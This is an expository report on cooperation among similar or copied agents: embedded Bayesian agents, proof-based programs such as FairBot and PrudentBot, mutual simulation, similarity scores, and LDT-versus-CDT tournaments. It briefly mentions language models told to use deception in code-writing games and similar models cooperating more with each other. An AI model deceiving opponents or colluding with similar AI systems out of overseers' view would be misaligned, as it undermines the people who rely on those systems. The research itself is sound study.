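In the framework's main example, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing they are copies. Because δ = 0, neither has any reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds, but past rounds still give each player evidence about the other.

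Each agent assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the other player follows the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the two policies are independent draws from the same pool. All policies are deterministic, and an indifferent agent defects. The agents are in fact copies with the same prior, so they make the same move in every round.

Suppose they have both defected for k rounds. Let m_k be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. If the players share one policy, that single policy accounts for both players' moves, so the history has probability m_k. If the policies are independent, two separate policies must each happen to defect k times, which has probability m_k². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

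c_k = α·m_k / (α·m_k + (1 − α)·m_k²) = α / (α + (1 − α)·m_k).

The agent's next move does not alter this probability, because either move is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If the other player is a copy, it will make the same move as the agent. If it is not, its move does not vary with the agent's. So c_k plays exactly the role of b. In the running game, cooperating changes the agent's expected payoff by 2c_k − 1, and the agent cooperates once c_k is above 1/2. In terms of the prior, this means

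α > m_k / (1 + m_k).

For example, let α = 0.25 and m_k = 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−k). A fifth of the policies in the pool would defect forever against a defector. Among the rest, half of those still defecting stop doing so each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far (k) | m_k | Probability that the other is a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
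| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | +0.05 |

The agents defect for three rounds, earning 1 each time, and cooperate in the fourth. This first joint cooperation is much stronger evidence that they are copies than the defections were, because only one policy in twenty would defect exactly three times and then switch. The probability that the other agent is a copy rises to 87 percent, and both cooperate from then on, earning 2 per round.

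If α is above 1/2, the agents cooperate from the first round. As the rounds go by, m_k falls toward m, the share of policies that would defect forever against a defector. If α is at most m/(1 + m), the probability of a copy never reaches the threshold, so the agents never cooperate. Here m is 0.2, so they cooperate only if α is above 1/6. At α = 0.15, the probability of a copy rises toward 47 percent, and the agents defect forever even though they are identical.

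The agents get stuck because two copies might defect forever, and so would two unrelated defectors, so they can't tell from endless defection whether they are copies. If both tried cooperating once, they would learn a great deal. But with δ = 0, an agent gives no weight to later rounds, when that knowledge would be useful.

The correlation in this example grows with experience, whereas in Neal's model of Alice and Sue it shrinks. The embedded agent is trying to work out whether one policy produces both players' moves, and each time the moves match, this becomes more likely.

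### When the other player is not a copy

The same formulas give such an agent's payoff against other opponents. Against a player who always defects, the agent with α = 0.25 defects for three rounds, then cooperates in the fourth and gets 0 instead of 1. Since the opponent defected in that round, the agent concludes that it is not playing a copy and defects from then on. The test loses it 1 in total, whereas the same test against a real copy gains it 1 in every round.

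An agent with α above 1/2 can make a mistake that lowers its payoff more. Suppose it meets Arbital's rock with "cooperate" written on it. The agent cooperates in the first round, sees the rock do the same, and becomes more confident that the rock is a copy. It never observes anything that contradicts this belief, so it goes on cooperating and earns 2 per round, though defecting would earn it 3.

A single mistake can also end cooperation in the example. Two deterministic copies with the same history can't make different moves, so if one player defects by accident, each agent's probability that the other is a copy falls to zero. With δ = 0, both agents would then defect for the rest of the game. A prior that allowed for copies that sometimes make mistakes would avoid this, but each matching move would be weaker evidence of a copy.

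### Subjective embedded equilibria and embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation with δ = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces two equilibrium concepts that can include it.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the other player's move varies with its own. Those beliefs must match how the players actually behave. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to share one account of what would follow from moves that nobody makes. This account is a probability distribution over the universes that the real relationship between the agents allows. For example, if both players must run the same program, it includes only universes in which they do.

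If an agent is certain to cooperate, the probability that the other player defects given that the agent defects is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The framework handles this by treating certainty as the limit of near-certainty. Suppose the agent believes that with probability 1 − ε both players cooperate, and with probability ε both defect. However small ε is, the agent believes that if it defects, the other player does too, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

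The agent could instead believe that the other player would still cooperate in those rare cases. Defecting would then seem to be worth 3, and mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium. More generally, if the other player would also defect in a fraction b of the cases where the agent defects, defecting is worth 3 − 2b. Cooperating is better when b is above 1/2, the same threshold as before. But now the agent never defects, so it gets no evidence about b from play.

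Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, since the shared account can hold the other players' policies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse. For example, cooperation between twins in a single round is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

The convergence theorem has two conditions. The first is again a grain of truth, but each agent must now give positive probability to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. The second, a "grain of uncertainty", is that each agent gives positive probability to every finite history, including those in which it makes moves it would never choose. Suppose both conditions hold in an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees every move. Then for any margin ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded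 equilibrium for the rest of the game, except that their beliefs may be off by up to ε. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their behavior also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

Both conditions hold in the example with copies, and the two agents share a prior. They approach the equilibrium in which both cooperate when α = 0.25, and the one in which both defect when α = 0.15. Like Kalai and Lehrer's result, the theorem guarantees that agents approach an equilibrium, but not that it is a good one.

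### The grain of truth and unlimited depth

A grain of truth is easy to check in the example because the agents follow simple policies that the pool already contains, such as "defect for three rounds, then cooperate". In general, a grain of truth is hard to arrange. Agent 1's prior must include agent 2's policy, which is a best response to agent 2's own prior, and that prior must include agent 1's policy. Adding the missing policy to one agent's prior changes that agent's best response, and the new best response may be missing from the other agent's prior.

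Earlier researchers broke this circle for ordinary Bayesian agents with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this construction to embedded agents and adds a second one, a universal predictor that can predict agents that use it. The second construction requires all agents to share one prior and lets them plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Both constructions come with a proof that consistent beliefs exist, but a real computer could run neither.

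With a grain of truth, each agent comes to predict the other correctly, including how the other responds to its own predictions of the agent, and so on without limit. In the framework's terms, this is infinite-order theory of mind. Yet the agents with α = 0.15 still defect forever. Ordinary Bayesian learners with a grain of truth also predict each other correctly in the long run, and they too defect when δ = 0. However deeply the agents in this model predict each other, they cooperate only if they give enough prior probability to being alike.

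### How much depends on the prior

The outcome depends on the starting value of α, and the framework's argument for a high one is based on Occam's razor. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many words to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favors simple hypotheses should favor copies. The framework also includes a proof that under a standard prior of this kind, which weights each universe by the length of its shortest description, an agent's own policy is always informative about its environment.

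This argument supports some link but not necessarily a strong one. It gives any one universe with two copies a higher probability than any one universe with two different agents. But there are far more ways to pair different agents, and α is the total probability of all the universes with copies. That total depends on the language used to write the descriptions. A preference for simplicity also favors the policy of always defecting, which is about as simple as a policy can be. A larger share of permanent defectors raises m, which raises the α needed for cooperation.

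A second difficulty is that an agent can behave in the same way for a different reason. An ordinary Bayesian agent that reasons causally, but gives probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves, thinks that cooperating might *make* the other player cooperate. After k rounds of mutual defection, the history has probability 1 under the copying hypothesis and m_k under an independent policy. The probability of copying is therefore α/(α + (1 − α)·m_k), which equals c_k. The causal agent starts cooperating in the same round as the embedded agent and keeps cooperating permanently.

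The causal agent's belief in a copying environment is false, since the players move simultaneously and neither copies the other. Simplicity is also a weaker reason to hold this belief than to believe that the two agents are identical. But an observer who saw only the moves could not tell which kind of agent was playing, so cooperation between similar agents is weak evidence about how they reason.

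Equilibrium predicts even less when the agents don't know the payoffs in advance or can't see everything that happens. In such environments, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any change in its behavior would lead to disaster never changes, so it never learns that it was wrong. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibria, so this is a weakness of the subjective approach in general.

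In the running game, defecting always gives at least 1, so an agent that knows the payoffs and predicts correctly will not settle for an average below 1. If the agent had to learn the payoffs, it might cooperate forever with a defector, earning 0, because it wrongly believed that defecting would be worse. More exploration would help. Bayesian agents explore when they expect the information to be useful later, but earlier work has found that they often explore too little to overcome a belief that an untried action would be disastrous.

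### Planning a few moves ahead

The agents so far choose the best policy for the entire future. Real systems can't search that far, so the framework also includes agents that plan only k moves ahead. This kind of reasoning depth measures how far an agent searches through its own future moves, not how many levels of belief it attributes to the other player. When δ = 0, only the current round counts, so planning further ahead changes nothing, but the number of belief levels can still matter.

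A k-step planner tries out every sequence of k moves. For everything after that, it relies on its self-model, its prediction of how it will behave. So even a one-step planner takes the distant future into account, but it optimizes only its next move.

Agents that plan only a few steps ahead can come to act like agents that plan further. A one-step planner's self-model may be poor at first. As the agent observes its own moves, the self-model learns to predict moves that one step of planning has already improved. Planning one step on top of those predictions amounts to planning two steps. For an agent that plans k steps, the effective depth grows from k to 2k and upward in the same way.

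This process can also stall. Suppose that δ = 0.9 in the running game, and that the agent knows its opponent defects until the agent has cooperated twice in a row, then cooperates until the agent defects. After any defection by the agent, the opponent again waits for two cooperative moves in a row. Suppose also that the agent's self-model predicts that it will always defect.

The table shows how much the agent's discounted payoff changes if, instead of defecting throughout, it cooperates for its whole planned sequence and then, as its self-model predicts, defects.

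| Moves planned | Gain from cooperating for all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.28 |
| 3 | +0.37 |
| No limit | +6.20 |

The one-step and two-step planners always defect, as their self-models predict, so they have no reason to revise those predictions. A three-step planner starts cooperating, and its self-model then learns to predict cooperation. The third step of planning thus raises the agent's long-run average payoff from 1 to 2 per round.

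*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that k-step planners approach full planners if several conditions hold. The most demanding condition limits how much the agent's loss from following its self-model can grow after it makes an unexpected move. At δ = 0.9, the loss must grow by less than about 11 percent. In the case above, the agent loses 6.2 by following its self-model if it has just defected, but 8 if it has just cooperated once, because the reward is then closer. The loss grows by 29 percent, so the condition fails.

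It is not known whether any natural family of beliefs meets the condition. The simplicity-based prior does not always meet it. For every fixed k, there is a version of that prior and a computable environment in which a k-step planner never approaches full planning, even with a grain of truth. The prior makes the agent nearly certain that it will return to its usual action after deviating for k moves, so a plan that needs a longer deviation never looks worthwhile. An agent that keeps increasing its planning depth during the game avoids this problem.

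### Evidence from trained agents and language models

The framework is meant as an idealized model of agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained models behind today's AI systems. A foundation model predicts its own next actions and its observations as one sequence, roughly as an embedded agent does. The same team reports in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) that optimally planning foundation-model agents consistently converge to stable cooperation in simplified social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The team attributes this to similarity inference, in which an agent that considers cooperating takes this as a sign that a similar partner will cooperate too.

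If that explanation is right, agents should cooperate less with partners that are unlike them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* provides some evidence of this from 276 pairs of language models playing eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more, though they also produced less novel and creative work. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as differences in the two models' capabilities.

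Similarity inference could explain this, but so could a shared habit of cooperating. Two models with similar training may both have that habit and cooperate without inferring anything about each other. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change what a model believes about its partner while keeping the partner the same.

Similar agents can also learn to cooperate for reasons unrelated to their similarity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against simple opponents that chose each move from the previous round's outcome, using randomly chosen rules. It had to work out from play which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under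 each of two training methods, one of which was inspired by the embedded framework.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained a learner only against the simple opponents, and it learned to identify each one during the game and switch to a best response. They then froze this learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but gives the extortionate agent the larger share of the gains. The first learner ended up with less than its opponent because it adapted so well. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

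The cooperation disappeared when the learners trained only against each other. It also disappeared when they were told at the start of each game whether their opponent was another learner and, if not, which rules it followed. If the learners had cooperated because they inferred that they were alike, this information should have made cooperation easier. Instead they defected, because they no longer had to adapt during the game and so their opponents could no longer extort them.

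## Agents that can read, simulate or compare one another

An agent that sees only its opponent's moves has to guess how closely their choices are linked. Software agents can sometimes check this before moving, by reading the opponent's source code, running a copy of it, or receiving a measure of how similar the two programs are.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then chooses a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each in a single round of the running game. Any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot, because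 CliqueBot defects.

Causal reasoners can reach this equilibrium. The players choose their programs before the programs read each other, so a player's choice of program causes the opposing program to cooperate or defect.

CliqueBot is brittle, however, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that cooperate with more opponents but are still unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. An unexploitable program therefore never earns 0 in this report's example game. This is a modest requirement, since a program that always defects also meets it.

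### How FairBot cooperates with itself

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about what a program will output. FairBot is unexploitable as long as these axioms prove only true statements.

FairBot's behavior against itself is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with a limited proof search. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

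The copies cooperate because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Suppose that arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves P itself. The argument for FairBot has five steps:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. So if P is provable, P is true.
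3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
5. Each copy finds a proof of P and cooperates.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. So is "S is provable", because any given proof can be verified in arithmetic. Together these yield a proof of P, so P is true by the theorem's assumption. This shows that if S is provable, then P is true. That statement is equivalent to S, so the argument has proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

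If P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate, the same argument works even if their code differs, such as when they're written in different programming languages.

Two FairBots end up cooperating rather than defecting because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares FairBot with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. Since two FairBots with a long enough search cooperate, two CupodBots must defect. They earn 1 each, even though they are exact copies and their rule seems more trusting.

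The same symmetry solves a previously open problem about what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the words exchanges the two programs and reverses both moves, so the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that their system also automatically writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

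### PrudentBot and the limits of proof

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates no matter what it reads. FairBot earns 2 this way but would earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and illustrate it with a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus has technically "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would spread it in return.

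PrudentBot avoids the mistake by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot passes the DefectBot test, but CooperateBot fails it.

The DefectBot test requires slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, but arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom for this test. Without it, PrudentBot would not cooperate with its own copy.

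The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, Barasz and colleagues' term for agents whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponent's behavior. Some modal agents consider only how the opponent treats them. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both programs provably cooperate with it. To tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart, an agent has to consider how the opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does.

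No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Every modal agent also has limited predictive power. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with some slower-moving variant of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues conclude only that a decision theory that handles such cases is possible, not that it is practical.

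### Longer proof search as a threshold

No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's version of FairBot considers only proofs shorter than k characters. If k is too small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is too long. Critch proves that two copies of this FairBot cooperate with each other once k is above some threshold.

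The threshold exists because the length of the required proof grows much more slowly than k. The proof has to include k, which is part of both programs' code, but writing k takes only about log₂ k characters. Suppose the shortest proof takes 1,000 + 50 log₂ k characters. At k = 1,000 it takes about 1,500 characters and does not fit, but at k = 2,000 it takes only about 50 more and fits easily. The copies would earn 1 each for any k below about 1,530 and 2 each for any k above that.

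Here reasoning depth is the length of the proof search. A longer search helps only when it takes a player past the threshold for finding a proof, and both players must be past it. A FairBot whose search is too short to find any proof always defects. An opposing FairBot then can't prove that the first will cooperate, however long it searches, so it defects too and both earn 1.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ in more than their search limit. Any two programs cooperate with each other if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, each searches further when its opponent's code is longer, and both have high enough search limits.

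Critch regards this as a challenge to CDT. The argument resembles Soares and Fallenstein's point about copies. No program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome a CDT agent hopes for is unattainable. A CDT agent choosing which program to submit does not face this problem, because FairBot reads the submitted code and responds to it.

Proofs are also hard to find for many real systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

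Language models can read code without proving anything about it, but they make mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. An agent that relied on such predictions could be exploited.

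Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play each other. Each model revised its program after reading the opponent's previous one. Models instructed to use deception did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

### Running the opponent's code

A program can also simulate its opponent to predict its move. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot prevents this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

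An opponent that always defects against this program earns 1 + 2ε on average, while one that always cooperates earns 2, so cooperating is better if ε is below 1/2. The same condition applies to tit for tat in a repeated game with δ = 1 − ε, because each level of simulation acts like a round in which the program copies its opponent's previous move.

The method can fail with three players. Each program then has to simulate two others, each of which may start two more simulations, and for small ε the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that all the simulations stop at the same depth.

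### Recursive joint simulation

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider a device that shows both agents a simulation of their own encounter before they act. If there is only one simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are real and that their moves can't influence anyone else's, so they defect.

In the recursive version, the simulated agents have the same device and watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each attempt to start another simulation fails with a small probability f, in which case the agents at that level must act immediately. The agents one level up see what they did and choose their own moves, and this continues up to the real agents. Only the real agents' moves determine the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

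This is strategically equivalent to a repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and each level above it to the next round. The real agents are the kth pair to act with probability (1 − f)^(k−1) × f. In an infinitely repeated game, round k has a share δ^(k−1) × (1 − δ) of the total weight. The two expressions are equal when

δ = 1 − f.

Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games. A failure probability of 1 percent corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99.

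We can check the equivalence in the running game. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, and an agent has seen only cooperation. The agent is real with probability f, in which case defecting earns 3. It is simulated with probability 1 − f, in which case its defection leads the real agents to defect and earn 1 each. Defecting is therefore worth 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f, while cooperating is worth 2.

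| Failure probability f | Equivalent δ | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 2.40 | 2 |

CDT agents can cooperate in this way because a simulated agent's move affects what the real agents see, and therefore what they do. Kovařík and colleagues emphasize that this does not require taking a side on Newcomb's problem. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should estimate the chance that it is in a simulation, but most of the proposed rules give the same answer here, because by the time each agent acts, it knows how many simulations lie below it.

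The equivalence also extends to the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair arrangements in which one player must accept exploitation at every tenth level. A known limit on the number of simulations has the same effect as a known last round, because agents who have seen the maximum number know they are real.

The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange in simple settings. For example, two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate after seeing the results of nested simulations. Hiding the difference would be much harder if the programs had to make the donations through real bank accounts, because every simulation would need a convincing copy of the bank's systems.

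### When the option to simulate helps

In recursive joint simulation, both agents see the simulations without giving up any payoff. An earlier paper by the same team, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), covers games in which only one player can simulate the other and must give up some payoff to do so.

In its main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the company and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, the company would probably defect, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything.

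Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. In the new equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company defects 7 percent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If simulation became cheaper, the company would defect less often, but Alice would not simulate more often. She has to simulate just often enough to make the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and that frequency does not depend on her costs.

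Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. Except in certain games with ties, simulation creates a new equilibrium that is also better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

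In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the player who simulates can benefit from simulation. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. For example, two people might start a profitable business and keep one partner's share in a password-protected account. If the other partner could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business.

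One-sided simulation does not help in the prisoner's dilemma either if the simulating player always chooses the best response to what it learns, as Kovařík and colleagues assume. The best response is always to defect, so the information does not change the player's move. Simulation can support cooperation in this game only if the simulating player follows a conditional policy, such as copying the simulated move, and the opponent knows this.

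### A tournament of simulating programs

In 2014, members of the LessWrong forum entered eleven programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds. A program scored 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Before each move, a program could run its opponent's code against itself or other programs, with any history of moves it chose. It also had to handle simulations that did not finish in time.

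All the programs played each other, roughly the top half advanced to the next stage, and this continued until a winner or a tie remained. The organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third, and TatForTit came fourth.

| Program | Simulates opponents | Survived first stage | Won or tied for first | Against its own copy |
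|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot | Yes | 1,000 | 968 | Cooperates |
| DavidMonRoBot | Yes | 1,000 | 968 | Cooperates |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | Yes | 968 | 963 | Cooperates |
| TatForTit | Yes | 36 | 32 | Cooperates |
| SwitchBot | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | Cooperates |
| SimHatingTitForTat | No | 1,000 | 0 | Cooperates |
| TwoFacedTit | Yes | 999 | 0 | Cooperates |
| SimpleTFTseerBot | Yes | 0 | 0 | Cooperates |
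| Pip | Yes | 0 | 0 | Defects |
| AnderBot | No | 0 | 0 | Cooperates until a random defection |
| DefectBot | No | 0 | 0 | Defects |

The top three programs used simulation to work out whether their opponent would punish a defection. If so, they generally cooperated; otherwise, they defected. They cooperated with each other throughout the final in 963 of the 1,000 runs, even though every program could identify the last round.

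Simulation can prevent backward induction because a program can punish a defection before it happens. One participant described a strategy that cooperates until round 98 and then simulates the last two rounds. If the opponent would defect in either, the program defects immediately. An opponent that plans to defect at the end then scores at most 3 points in the last three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. The simulations eventually end because each one looks at a later round and the game has a last round.

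A program could do well without simulation. SimHatingTitForTat never simulated, but it survived the first stage every time and had the second-highest average score. It played tit for tat until its opponent departed from tit for tat, and then always defected. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well as his own program, because so few opponents could be exploited.

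More elaborate reasoning did not guarantee success. Pip used almost 500 lines of code to classify its opponents and choose a plan, but it always defected against a copy of itself and never survived the first stage. These results come from only one field of eleven programs, and most matches went the same way each time, so the 1,000 runs are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be.

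The tournament also rewarded programs for outscoring the others rather than for earning a high payoff. TatForTit won 32 times by defecting near the end of its matches. It beat CheeseBot 298 to 293, although both would have scored 300 by cooperating throughout. Defecting made sense only because it lowered CheeseBot's score more than TatForTit's own.

### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Two agents that cannot read or simulate each other may still know something about how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players who submit policies whose only input is a noisy measure of how much the policies differ.

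In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference can't exceed 1, so both always cooperate and earn 2 each in the running game.

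Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, so the gap is now 0.1. This player cooperates only if the random number is at most 0.8, which happens 80 percent of the time. The other player cooperates if its random number is at most 0.9, which happens 90 percent of the time. The first player gains 0.2 by cooperating less often but loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 because the other player does too, so its payoff is still 2.

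The running game is exactly at the boundary here because the other player's probability of cooperating falls half as fast as one's own, which has the same effect as a correlation b of 1/2. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, lowering the threshold to 0.9 would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3. Raising the threshold above 1 never helps, because it makes the other player defect more often without changing one's own behavior.

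Players who submit policies can reason causally, because changing one's policy changes the score that the other policy receives. If both players choose a threshold of 0.5, each cooperates half the time and earns 1.5, and neither gains by changing its threshold alone. They may still end up in a worse equilibrium, in which both choose thresholds of 0 or below and always defect.

A similarity score can make it easier to agree on a fair outcome. In a repeated game, patient players may have to choose between equal payoffs and a split such as 2.4 and 1.2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under three conditions on the score, every equilibrium gives the players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. The score must treat the players symmetrically, copies must appear at least as similar as any other pair, and a player must be able to appear as different as possible whatever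 move it makes. The result covers symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, including the running game. Without such conditions, some scores can support the same wide range of outcomes as the folk theorem.

The score also has to detect important differences, such as one added line that makes a copy defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both players can change their moves without changing what the other observes, deterministic programs can achieve only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their experiments, an equilibrium could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information about each other.

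Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate using a similarity score. They built a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1 and full defection gave each −5. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26.

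The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. When these networks later trained against each other, they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players usually earned nearly the same amount. The networks cooperated almost fully at the start of this second phase but quickly became somewhat less cooperative as each learned to respond to the other.

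## Who earns more when correlated and causal reasoners share a population

Two correlated reasoners can earn more together than two causal reasoners. In a mixed population, however, causal reasoners also meet correlated ones and may profit from their cooperation, so correlated reasoners can earn less than causal reasoners even though they cooperate more.

### Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent

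The standard example comes from Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a tournament in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent each play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent. No agent can tell which kind it is facing.

The LDT agents all reach the same decision. If they cooperate, each earns 2 in 98 matches and 0 against the CDT agent, or 196 in total. If they defect, each earns 1 in all 99 matches, or 99 in total. They therefore cooperate and average about 1.98 per match. The CDT agent defects against all of them and earns 3 per match.

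Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on the example, could not see how LDT was losing, since an LDT agent earns about twice what it would get by defecting and fails only if its aim is to outscore the CDT agent. The payoff comparison is correct if all 99 LDT agents switch to defecting together. But if a second CDT agent replaces just one LDT agent, it earns 3 in each of 98 matches and 1 against the other CDT agent, for a total of 295, while the agent it replaced earned 196. So the group earns more by sharing LDT, although any single member would earn more by switching to CDT alone.

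### Is the contest fair?

The tournament looks like a counterexample to the claim, often made by defenders of LDT, that LDT does at least as well as CDT on every fair problem and better on some. The CDT agent faces 99 LDT agents while each LDT agent faces only 98, but Yudkowsky removes this small asymmetry by having one contestant of either kind play against 98 LDT agents. An LDT contestant then averages 2 and a CDT contestant averages 3.

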